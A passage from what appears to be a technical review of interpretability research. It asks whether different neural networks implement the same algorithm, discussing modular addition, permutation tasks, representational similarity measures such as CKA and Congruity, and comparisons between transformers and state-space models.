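Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that even the concatenated networks belong to the same family, because a disc is a flattened torus. Adding the coordinates of the two inputs turns the torus into the disc, but this loses information. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are both at the centre of the disc but at different points on the torus. A causal model with separate variables for the two inputs at this stage would therefore fit the torus but not the disc. Zhong and colleagues had already reported that concatenating the embeddings led to "radically different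 behaviors".

The networks may share a rule that connects each neuron's inputs and outputs. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that in networks with ReLU neurons and no attention, the phase of a neuron's output is the sum of its two input phases. The doubling that Yip and colleagues found is the special case in which the input phases are equal. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if every neuron follows this rule and the input phases are random and independent, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

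Each neuron responds when the two inputs are near its preferred values, and it raises the output for the sum of those values. This rule is a better candidate for a shared algorithm than the approximate cosets are. It is falsifiable, because a neuron that raised an output unrelated to its preferred inputs would violate it. The rule doesn't specify whether a neuron's two preferred inputs are equal, which is the difference between the disc and the torus.

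The wave model behind the phase rule is an approximation. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* found input weights close to a square wave, which jumps between two values. A single smooth wave accounts for only about 81% of a square wave's variance. The phase rule could still hold, since it concerns where each wave peaks, not its exact shape.

### The dispute over permutations

Researchers have had a similar argument about networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a fixed number of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and applying two in sequence always produces one of the 120. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the usual task, in which the network is given two permutations and has to output their combination. In that setup, the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and has to work out the results for the rest.

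In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded that such networks turn each permutation into a matrix and multiply the matrices. They proposed this as a universal algorithm for a class of mathematical operations. The Clock would be a special case, since a two-by-two matrix can represent a rotation, and multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that test simple facts about the result, such as whether it moves the object in position 1 to position 5. The first permutation moves that object to an intermediate position, and the second has to move it from there to position 5. The network assigns each intermediate position a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The first permutation contributes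 the number for the position where it puts the object, and the second contributes the negative of the number for the position that it maps to position 5. If the positions match, the two contributions cancel and the neuron stays inactive. Otherwise, either this neuron or a partner with the opposite signs becomes active.

An active neuron therefore rules out one possible fact about the result. There are 25 such facts, one for each combination of starting and final position, and together they identify any of the 120 permutations. The permutations that satisfy one of these facts form a coset, which is why McCracken and colleagues saw this work as support for their account.

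Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had overlooked. The networks do use matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues thought, but the matrices act on a small, fixed set of vectors and only rearrange them. For permutations of four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Because there are only a few corners, a neuron that measures where one of them has moved can take only a few values, and these values correspond to cosets. This explains why one team found matrices and the other found cosets.

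Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that examines a network's weights and proves a minimum accuracy without trying every input. A correct explanation should make this possible by letting the program skip most of the computation. For permutations of five objects, the program ran three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation may be incomplete or the proof method may be too crude.

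Here the disagreement was about two descriptions of one kind of network, and a more detailed description resolved it. Wu's result suggests that the coset account and the matrix account were each partly right, although McCracken and colleagues had treated the coset account as refuting the matrix account.

### Two ways a difference can vanish

A reported difference between two algorithms can disappear because a coarser description covers both, or because the finer description of at least one was wrong. Only the first case supports the grain argument, because the algorithms still differ under the finer description. In the second case, the reported difference never existed at any level of description.

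Modular multiplication is a clear example of a mistaken finer description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows that networks that multiply seem to use every frequency at once because the numbers are listed in the wrong order. Networks that add do not show this pattern, so researchers had thought that networks that multiply ran a different and less interpretable algorithm. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their places in this list, counting from 0. The number 2 is in place 2 and 6 is in place 3, so the answer is in place 5. The number there is 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. In this order, multiplication is addition on a dial with six positions, and the many frequencies reduce to a few.

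Zhong and colleagues found embeddings that did not look circular in about two-thirds of their one-layer transformers, and took them as a sign of further algorithms. McCracken and colleagues found that these shapes appear when a plot combines two directions with different frequencies, and that plotting directions with the same frequency gives ordinary circles.

The template of McCracken and colleagues removes the difference between the Clock and the Pizza in the first way. It would still hold even if Model B added angles exactly as Zhong and colleagues described. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remove the difference in the second way, and their result would matter even to someone who rejected the template as too coarse.

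The Clock and the Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues describe them, are different procedures, because only the Clock multiplies the inputs and only the Pizza has trouble with opposite pairs. The networks named after them seem much more alike. Both start from something close to a disc, and the remaining differences appear to be matters of degree, namely how far the neurons' phases separate and how much the difference between the inputs affects the logits.

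Activation patching could test this more directly by copying Model B's activations just after attention from one run into another with the same sum. The logits shouldn't change if Model B runs the Clock, but they should change if it relies on a disc, unless a later step compensates. None of these papers reports this experiment.

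## Testing whether two networks share an algorithm without naming it

To compare two networks using causal abstraction, researchers first have to come up with a candidate algorithm to test. For modular addition this took several teams, who still disagree about the details, and nobody has a plausible candidate for most of what language models do. A test that compared two networks directly would avoid this problem. It could also save work, because if a small model and a large one run the same algorithm, researchers can learn the algorithm by studying the small one.

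To test whether two networks share an algorithm without naming it, researchers have to compare things they can measure in any network, such as activations, how the activations change from one step to the next, or the effects of interventions. The hard part is showing that networks that match on one of these measures also use the same algorithm.

### Comparing activations

The simplest method is to run both networks on the same inputs and compare their activations. The neurons of one network don't correspond to those of the other, so many measures instead compare which inputs produce similar activations within each network. If "cat" and "dog" produce similar activations in the first network and "car" produces very different ones, these measures check whether the same is true in the second.

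A common measure of this kind is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. *MIPIC* (2026) gives the formula

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

K is a table of how similar each pair of inputs is in the first network, and L is the corresponding table for the second. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how well the two tables agree after subtracting their averages. The CKA score is 1 if the tables agree perfectly, apart from their overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating the activations or reordering the neurons doesn't change the linear CKA score.

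Stretching some directions more than others changes the linear CKA score. Suppose two networks encode the same two unrelated quantities, but one encodes the first ten times as strongly as the second, and the other does the reverse. Their linear CKA is only about 0.02, although the next layer of either network can easily correct for the difference in strength. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that the score can be arbitrarily close to zero for networks that compute exactly the same function.

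CKA can also rank networks in the wrong order. The difference and match networks for the equality task both compare the objects within each pair, while the crossed network compares the wrong objects. Yet across their 16 inputs, the first layers of the difference and match networks have a linear CKA of 0.2, while those of the difference and crossed networks have 0.4. Linear regression, another common way to compare activations, can't distinguish the match network from the crossed network. It predicts exactly a third of the variance in the difference network's first layer from the activations of either one.

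Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much a network's hidden activations can vary while its output stays the same. They studied two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x. We can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse without changing the output, because the two changes cancel. The hidden activations can therefore change almost arbitrarily. For a network that had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They also made the activations of a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits form a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its answers on the training set.

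Two networks can also compute different functions from the same hidden activations, if they differ only in their later weights. When Braun and colleagues used regression to predict one network's activations from another's, the score depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had found, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

Despite these results, similarity still has some value as evidence. Braun and colleagues proved that when their linear networks must also tolerate random changes to their weights, the task determines how similarly they represent different inputs. If ordinary training favours such networks, similar activations may reflect a shared task structure, but that has to be established for the networks in question.

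*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that similar representations guarantee similar function. It counts two representations as functionally similar for a task if both preserve what the task requires, and as representationally similar if both preserve the whole input. The guarantee follows from those definitions, but it concerns what a later layer could get from the activations, and two networks can hold the same information and use it differently.

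Interventions test more directly whether networks use a variable. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes a method that learns a rotation of each network's activations so that a variable, such as a running count, occupies its own coordinates. Researchers then copy the values of those coordinates from one network into the other and check whether the second continues as if it had reached the first network's count. They don't have to specify the full algorithm, but they still have to know what the copied variable should do.

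### Interpretive equivalence

Sun and Toneva wanted a test that doesn't need an algorithm or a named variable. They define two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement both. A network implements an interpretation if the interpretation is a causal abstraction of the network under the alignment maps the researcher allows.

For example, the difference and match networks both implement the coarse equality algorithm, but only the difference network implements the version that records which object in a pair is larger. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but they aren't equivalent because different sets of networks implement them.

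Few sets will match exactly, so Sun and Toneva measure the distance between them. They find the distance from each network in either set to the nearest network in the other, and take the largest. This is the Hausdorff distance, and two interpretations are approximately equivalent if it is small. They call the greatest distance between any two networks within one set interpretive compression. A coarse interpretation usually has high compression, because very different networks can implement it.

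Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva connect these distances to one they can measure, called linear representation distance. This is the error that remains after the best linear transformation of one network's activations into the other's. They calculate it in both directions and keep the larger error.

Sun and Toneva then prove two bounds. If two interpretations are nearly equivalent, the activations of the two networks can't be far apart, except by an amount that depends on how much the outputs differ, how well the representations capture them, and how sensitive the representations are to small changes in the circuit. The second bound limits the distance between the interpretations to the distance between the activations, plus the compression of both interpretations and some similar error terms. When compression is high, this bound is loose,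 so two networks with nearly identical activations could have quite different interpretations. This is why they compare families of networks instead of single pairs.

### The Congruity procedure

Their test, Congruity, takes two models and works as follows:

1. Find parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter those parts to make variants of each model. The variants should keep the original's interpretation, because the parts that do the work are unchanged.
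3. Pick two variants of the first model and one of the second. Check whether the first model's variants are closer to each other than one of them is to the second model's variant.
4. Do the same with the models' roles reversed, and repeat with new variants.

Let p₁ be the proportion of trials in which the first model's variants are closer to each other, and p₂ the same proportion for the second model. The score is

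congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two families are indistinguishable, each proportion is about one half and the score is 1. If every variant is closer to its own family, both proportions are 1 and the score is 0.

The formula can mislead when the first model's variants are tightly clustered and the second model's are scattered widely around them. In that case, p₁ can be 1 while p₂ is 0, and the score is also 1 even though the families are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two proportions separately would reveal this.

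Researchers only have to identify parts that can be altered safely, which activation patching can do with fairly little compute. They don't have to find the smallest possible circuit, which is computationally intractable. But the test still depends on identifying these parts correctly. If researchers mistake a working part for an unused one, the variants may no longer share an interpretation.

Congruity lets researchers avoid naming the algorithm, but they still have to choose a level of description, which means deciding which differences between networks to ignore. Sun and Toneva say that this level depends entirely on which alterations researchers use to make the variants. Yanofsky faced the same choice when he listed the changes that leave a computer program essentially the same. Very small alterations make a model's variants nearly identical, so almost any other model will look different.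 Large alterations may make it hard to tell apart two models with different procedures.

### Detecting permutations

Sun and Toneva first tried the procedure on a task where they knew the right answer. The network receives ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, and has to decide whether they are a permutation, meaning that every number from 1 to 10 appears exactly once.

They wrote six algorithms for this. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways. One checks whether the sorted numbers alternate between odd and even. Another sorts them in descending order, adds each number's position, counting from 0, and checks whether the sums are equal. For a shorter list, 3, 1, 2, the sums 3 + 0, 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 are all equal, so the list is a permutation. The other two look for duplicates. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any count appears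 twice.

The researchers wrote the algorithms in RASP, a programming language whose programs can be converted into transformers. For each algorithm, they trained 100 networks so that interventions on them had the same effects as interventions on the converted program. The networks had two to six layers and embeddings 32 to 2,048 numbers long. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity, despite their different sizes. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two. The score therefore separated the six algorithms and also grouped the ones that share a major step, which suggests that it can measure degrees of similarity.

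The 0.43 is the average over a four-by-four block of scores, which seems to include each algorithm's comparison with itself. If those four comparisons all scored 1, the average between different sorting algorithms would be about 0.24. That is still far above 0.01, but it suggests that most of the sorting algorithms count as different under the test.

This is the best evidence for Congruity, because the algorithms were known in advance. But training also made the networks imitate a particular program's internal steps. Networks that learn a task without this constraint may encode the same steps in ways that a linear transformation can't match, so the test might work less well on them.

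### Identifying the indirect object

The second experiment used language models that nobody had trained to follow a chosen algorithm. The task was indirect object identification, where a model has to finish "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

Earlier studies had traced the circuits for this task. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit. Curt Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes share a circuit with one another but not with GPT-2. Sun and Toneva used these findings as the expected answer.

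They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with what those heads would have produced if the two names were swapped. (Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between words.) They then compared the variants' activations on 200 sentences.

Average congruity was 0.73 within one family of models and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the families. The largest Pythia model, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched the one with 160 million, so a researcher could study the smaller one instead.

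Congruity was unexpectedly high between the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and GPT-2 medium, and between the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva can't explain this, though they suggest that the attention heads that copy the correct name may be similar in these models.

A bigger problem is that the circuits differ only between model families, which also differ in architecture and training data. A shared architecture or shared training data could make activations similar within a family even if the models' algorithms differed. To rule this out, researchers would need two models from one family with different circuits, or models from different families with the same circuit.

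In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word of ordinary text with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity between the two tasks averaged 0.48. It was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, as they had expected for tokens that depend mostly on grammar, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions. These results are suggestive, but there was no known answer to check them against.

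### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, first isolates the part of a network's activations that the task depends on, instead of comparing all of them. This part, the core, consists of directions along which the activations vary a lot between inputs and strongly affect the output. Schiffman then checks whether keeping only the core preserves the behaviour and whether removing it destroys the behaviour.

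The clearest example is a set of three small transformers trained to predict a sequence built from four symbols. At each step, the sequence repeats the current symbol with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next one in a fixed cycle. This is a Markov chain, meaning that the next symbol depends only on the current one. The best possible predictor is right 75% of the time.

Each network had 64 activations at the stage Schiffman examined, but its core had only three dimensions. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8% in all three networks, while removing it lowered accuracy to between 23.7% and 26.1%, close to chance.

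The three cores pointed in almost completely different directions, at angles of 75 to 90 degrees to one another, but a linear transformation could match them closely. For each pair of cores, canonical correlation analysis, which finds the best-matching directions in two sets of data, gave correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and at least 0.927. The third correlation is stronger evidence of a match than the first two, because random three-dimensional parts of different networks had correlations of 0.89, 0.65 and only 0.16.

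For each core, Schiffman then fitted a matrix that predicts the next state from the current one, and compared the matrices' eigenvalues. Eigenvalues describe how a matrix stretches and rotates vectors, and they don't depend on the choice of coordinates. In all three networks, the eigenvalues nearly matched those of the Markov chain, which are 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5.

This shows that the cores hold the same information in different coordinates, but it is weak evidence that they process it in the same way. The networks read sequences generated by the chain, so a core that only recorded the current symbol would change from step to step just as the chain does, and its matrix would have the same eigenvalues. Two networks that used different procedures to compute their predictions from that symbol would both pass this test.

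A similar problem affects the results for modular addition. Schiffman trained three transformers to add modulo 53, averaged the core's state over all pairs of inputs with the same answer, and fitted a matrix that turns the average for each answer into the average for the next. Once the networks could handle new sums, the eigenvalues showed that adding 1 rotates this average state, as expected for numbers on circles, though the networks used different frequencies. But the averaging removes any effect of the difference between the two inputs, and that effect distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza.

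The size of a core also changes with training. The cores for modular addition grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 with further training under constant pressure towards small weights, as the networks came to use almost every available frequency. When Schiffman removed the pressure, the cores stayed small. Two networks can therefore have very different cores because one trained for longer.

### Cores in language models

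Schiffman also looked for cores in six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The first task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The key next to the cabinets is". In every model, the core was a single direction. Reversing the activations along it made the model prefer the wrong verb. In one case, the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75.

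The models' positions along this direction were also correlated across prompts, with coefficients of 0.92 to 0.97 between versions of GPT-2 and 0.62 to 0.94 between different families. But the cores were all near the end of the network, and in GPT-2 Large and Gemma 2 they were in the last layer. By then, a model that chooses the right verb has already computed whether the subject is singular or plural, so the shared direction encodes the result and is little evidence of how the models reached it.

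The results for indirect object identification go further because they connect two stages of the computation. Schiffman found one core at the repeated name and another at the last word of the prompt. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions, less than 5% of the size of each model's activations. On new sentences, reversing either core made the models choose the wrong name. Removing both brought performance close to chance, though not every model fell all the way to chance.

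Schiffman then used only normal runs to fit a matrix that predicts the second core from the first. When an intervention changed the first core, the matrix predicted 77% of the resulting change in the second, on average. For the important test, Schiffman applied one model's matrix to another model, using linear maps to translate between their cores. The matrix still predicted 60% of the change, but almost none when the maps were deliberately mismatched.

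This is good evidence that the six models share a causal relationship between two stages, despite their different architectures and training data. The maps were linear, and Schiffman tested them on prompts not used to fit them. A coarse description such as "record which name is repeated, then use that to choose the other one" would fit this result.

Sun and Toneva found a sharp difference between model families on the same task, but their result is compatible with Schiffman's. Schiffman didn't test Pythia, and the earlier studies distinguished Pythia from GPT-2 by the attention heads in its circuit, a much finer description than a matrix between two cores. Both studies also depend on researchers' choices about the task. Schiffman found the cores by comparing prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so the method searches for whatever carries that difference. Schiffman acknowledges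 that finding a core in a model with many abilities requires a precise question about its mechanism.

### Comparing dynamics

Another way to compare two systems is to ignore where their states are and look at how they change. Mathematicians call two systems conjugate if we can relabel the states of one so that it always moves exactly as the other does. If f is one step of the first system, g is one step of the second and h is the relabelling, then

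h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. For example, suppose one system halves a number at every step and another divides a number by eight. They are conjugate, because we can relabel every number in the first system with its cube. Starting from 2, the first goes to 1, and the cubes, 8 and 1, are a correct step of the second.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that conjugacy captures what people mean by "the same computation" in such systems. They use it to criticize dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each system, DSA fits a matrix that predicts how a set of measurements will change in one step. It then looks for a rotation or reflection that turns one matrix into the other. A close match means that the distance between the systems is small.

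The halving example shows how DSA can miss a real match. If we measure only the numbers themselves, the matrices are 1/2 and 1/8, and no rotation turns one into the other. Godara and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated a system that moves steadily towards a fixed point and relabelled its states with a wavy but reversible function. The two versions are conjugate, so their distance should be zero, but DSA gave distances of 0.5 to 0.8 once the function was wavy enough.

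A perfect match can also be misleading. For example, one system might move along an endless sequence of coin flips and another along an endless sequence of rolls of a three-sided die. If every possible measurement is included, a generalized rotation matches them perfectly. But the first system has 2ⁿ sequences that repeat every n steps and the second has 3ⁿ, so no relabelling of states can turn one system into the other.

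Godara and colleagues propose a replacement that accepts a match only if it comes from an actual relabelling of states. In their simulations of the wavy function, its distances never rose above about 0.08. But researchers have to supply a family of possible relabellings, and in every experiment the family included the correct one. In a real comparison, nobody would know whether it did, so a large distance could mean either that the systems differ or that the family left out the correct relabelling.

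Conjugacy is also too strict for some purposes, because it requires the systems to match step for step. For example, the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm take different numbers of steps, so no relabelling that pairs their starting states can make them match.

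## Comparing capabilities across architectures

People who say that two models have the same capability usually mean that both do well at some task. Others may take this to mean that both models will also cope with unfamiliar versions of the task, or that both need similar resources for it. An engineer may also assume that any findings about one model's circuits apply to the other. Each of these claims requires the models to be alike in a different way.

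| Claim | What the two models must share | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores on a test | The number of right answers on that test | A reliable difference in score |
| Equal behaviour on new kinds of input | Their answers on a stated, wider set of inputs | A kind of input that only one model handles |
| Equal cost as inputs grow | How fast the time, memory or width they need increases | Faster growth in one model |
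| Findings about one model's internals carry over | A causal model that covers the finding and abstracts both networks | An intervention with the predicted effect in only one model |

Two models can get equal scores on a test and still differ in what they can do. If each answers eight out of ten questions correctly, there may be only six that both get right. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, removed layers one after another from the end of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model's scores on tests of factual and common-sense knowledge fell steadily, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, stayed stable until they removed one particular layer. Before that point, the shortened model did about as well on MMLU as the full one, although it had lost much of its knowledge.

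One of the other claims can also be true when another is false. Two models can give the same answers on every input but use very different amounts of resources, like the two versions of Euclid's algorithm. The claim about resources resembles Pylyshyn's complexity equivalence, extended from steps to memory and width. A high score on Sun and Toneva's Congruity test can be indirect evidence for the claim about internals. The shared causal model only has to cover the part of the computation that the finding concerns, so it can fit two models with different scores.

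### Two ways to sort a list

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers trained to sort whole numbers. The networks behave alike on lists of the training length but differently on longer ones. In most experiments, each input was 16 different numbers chosen at random from a fixed range, and the network had to output them one at a time from smallest to largest. The networks had two layers with one attention head each, although one layer is enough for the task in principle.

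The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and all learned to sort 16 numbers with 100% accuracy. The team then switched off the attention in the second layer. Some networks, which the team called single-stage, still sorted perfectly. The rest, which it called two-stage, got almost no lists right. On lists of more than 16 numbers, the two-stage networks stayed almost perfect and the single-stage networks did not.

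To see why, consider what a network does at each step. It looks at the number it has just written and finds the next larger one in the list. The gap between the two tends to shrink as the list gets longer. If we draw K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the chance that the next number follows immediately is K/N. With numbers from 1 to 256, this gives:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 |
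|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

Single-stage networks handle small gaps badly, and these gaps are rare in training but common in long lists. The networks' attention spreads over several candidates for the next number. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers received a noticeable share of attention, compared with about 1.5 in each layer of a two-stage network. On lists eight times as long, the count was 8.7 in single-stage networks and 3.1 in the first layer of two-stage networks. In two-stage networks, the first layer mostly deals with small gaps and the second with large ones. Most two-stage networks could still find the next number at a gap of 1 without the second layer's attention.

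The weakness exists even at the training length. In another experiment, the team trained networks on lists of 32 numbers and tested them on lists of 32 consecutive numbers in random order. Two-stage networks got every step right, while single-stage networks got 89% right. The chance that a random list consists of consecutive numbers is about 10⁻³⁹, so a random test would almost certainly never include one. The two kinds of network were therefore functionally equivalent only on the lists of 32 numbers that were likely to be tested, not on all of them.

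A coarser description can't remove this difference. Even the one-variable model fits both kinds of network only on ordinary lists of the training length, because their outputs differ on long lists. We could make the networks match by leaving out long lists, or by treating badly sorted and well sorted lists as the same output. Leaving out long lists may be reasonable for someone who will only ever sort 16 random numbers, but either choice would give a wrong answer to anyone asking whether both networks can sort.

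However, the division into single-stage and two-stage isn't always the right level of detail for predicting this failure. The team also trained four-layer transformers, which turned out to need one, two, three or all four of their layers. Those that needed only the first layer failed on longer lists, and all the others succeeded, so whether a model needed two, three or four layers didn't affect the prediction.

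In other conditions, the division into single-stage and two-stage networks was too coarse to predict how well a network handled longer lists. When trained on lists of only four numbers, no two-stage network handled longer lists perfectly, and some did much better than others. Networks whose first layer attended more to the list at a gap of 1 tended to do better (a correlation of 0.77 with accuracy on lists of 256). Networks with two heads per layer could handle long lists even if they were single-stage.

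The pattern reversed for the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, where single-stage networks did better on long lists. Two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the smallest, which also happens more often in long lists. In both tasks, performance on long lists depends on how a network handles the inputs that become common as lists grow. The number of layers it uses predicts this only under particular conditions.

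### Two ways to keep track of changes

In the sorting study, the two mechanisms led to different amounts of error. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found a case where different mechanisms also led to different kinds of error. They trained versions of GPT-2 and Pythia to track up to 100 successive rearrangements of three or five objects and give the current order after each one.

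Some models appeared to combine the rearrangements in blocks that double in size with each layer. After one layer, the activations at the last position hold the combined effect of the last two rearrangements. After two layers they hold the combined effect of the last four, and after three, the last eight, so seven layers are enough for 100. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm, because it relies on the fact that grouping the rearrangements differently doesn't change the result as long as their order stays the same.

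Other models use the parity-associative algorithm. They first work out whether an even or an odd number of swaps would produce the current order. With five objects, this parity rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. The models then find the rest of the answer by working in blocks that double in size.

A description that mentions only the doubling largely fits both algorithms, and it correctly predicts how probe results change with depth. In both kinds of model, simple probes could decode the final order from the activations for longer series at higher layers, and the length grew roughly exponentially with depth. Someone who wants to know how many layers a model needs can ignore the difference between the algorithms.

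Someone who wants to predict a model's mistakes has to distinguish the associative mechanism from the parity-associative one. Li and colleagues measured the series length at which accuracy falls below 98%. In the associative models, accuracy on the order and on its parity fell below that level at the same length. In the parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate on longer series than the order did, so at some lengths these models gave wrong orders that still had the right parity. The associative models also tended to remain accurate on longer series than the parity-associative models did.

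These tests rule out some algorithms without proving that a model runs a particular one. Li and colleagues describe the expected results as necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm and say the exact mechanism is probably more complicated.

Architecture didn't determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, and size had little effect. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they hadn't. Training them on parity first switched even the pretrained Pythia models to the parity-associative algorithm. So when we compare transformers with another architecture, we can't assume that all transformers do the task the same way.

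Recurrent networks, which read an input one symbol at a time and update an internal state, are a simpler case. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained one to detect whether a series of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, using training series of at most 10 symbols. They described the network as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and counted two series as leading to the same state if they produced the same activations.

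Early in training, different sequences led to separate states, which formed a branching tree that fitted the training data. Further training merged states until their number was finite and every symbol led from one of them to another. The network then gave correct answers for sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. An ideal automaton for this task has two states, one for odd and one for even. The trained network could keep some redundant states for short sequences, but they didn't affect its answers. Predicting performance on long sequences therefore requires knowing whether the automaton is finite, but not exactly how many states it has.

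### Transformers and state-space models

State-space models, such as Mamba, are the main alternative to transformers for language. A transformer can access earlier tokens directly, whereas a state-space model compresses them into a state of fixed size. Mamba has no attention heads, so researchers can't compare it with a transformer part by part.

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compares what the two architectures need in order to learn from examples in their input. Each example contains some measurements and a result, which is a weighted sum of the measurements plus random noise. The model has to estimate the hidden weights from earlier examples and predict the next result. Its regret is its total extra error compared with the best possible predictor. If regret grows more slowly than the number of examples,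 the average extra error shrinks towards zero.

The versions of the task differ in which part is difficult. In the simplest, the model only has to combine evidence from earlier examples. The most basic forms of both architectures then have regret that grows with the square root of the number of examples, though the state-space model's regret is smaller by a constant factor. In another version, each result depends on measurements from an earlier position. Both architectures can reach the same rate of regret there, but the state-space model needs less memory.

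Attention instead has the advantage when the model has to find the right measurements by their content. Both architectures can again reach the same rate, but the state-space model must be exponentially wider. Attention can search the stored tokens for the relevant one. The state-space model has to keep the candidates distinct in its state because the relevant measurements can't be identified in advance.

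Two such models could score equally on a test if the state-space model were wide enough, but the claim that they need equal resources would still be false. Describing their procedures more coarsely would not make that claim true, because it doesn't change the width each model needs. The proofs cover what simplified versions of both architectures can represent, which may differ from what the models learn in training. But Arda and colleagues report that experiments with LLaMA-type transformers and Mamba-2 followed the same pattern.

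### Similar features

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared what the two architectures represent. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, ideally with only a few active at a time. They ran Mamba-130m and the transformer Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They then paired each of Mamba's 12,288 features with the Pythia feature that was most often active on the same tokens, and classed 99.98% of the pairs as strongly aligned.

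The percentage is weak evidence that the models share features, because Nagaraj and colleagues had no random baseline, as they acknowledge. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. They counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, a cutoff they chose after looking at the scores, and the highest score was only 0.41. Two unrelated features would score 0.35 if each were active on about 52% of tokens. Sparse features should be active far less often than that, but it is odd that nearly all the scores fall between 0.35 and 0.41.

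*Five Architectures, One Shared Space: Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) provides the missing comparison with chance. It compares Mamba with four transformers by measuring how often nearest neighbours match between two models' representations. Even the weakest pair that included Mamba matched at 35 to 43 times the rate expected by chance. The gap between Mamba and the transformers also depended on the layer. Three quarters of the way through the models, pairs with Mamba matched almost as often as pairs of transformers. At the last layer they matched clearly less often, with an average rate of 0.23 on one of the two sets of inputs, compared with 0.39 for pairs of transformers.

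Finding the same repeating signals in different models' number embeddings is too coarse a measure to show that the models represent digits the same way. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens of text and examined their embeddings for the numbers 0 to 999. All of the models had signals that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, but a list of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same signals.

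Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could tell a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, a kind of recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance, although its signal at a period of 10 was stronger than the transformer's. Such a signal shows only that the average embedding differs between last digits. If numbers with the same last digit are scattered widely enough, the groups overlap and a linear probe can't separate them.

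All three networks match on the coarse measure, but only two match on the finer one, and the finer measure doesn't separate transformers from recurrent networks. Architecture still matters, since the LSTM failed on the same data, but Fu and colleagues found that it could succeed once they added connections that carry activations past a layer.

### Similar circuits

Two models can share features without sharing circuits. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an activation similarity of 0.78 between Mamba and transformer circuits but a functional similarity of only 0.23. Intervening on the circuits gives more specific evidence.

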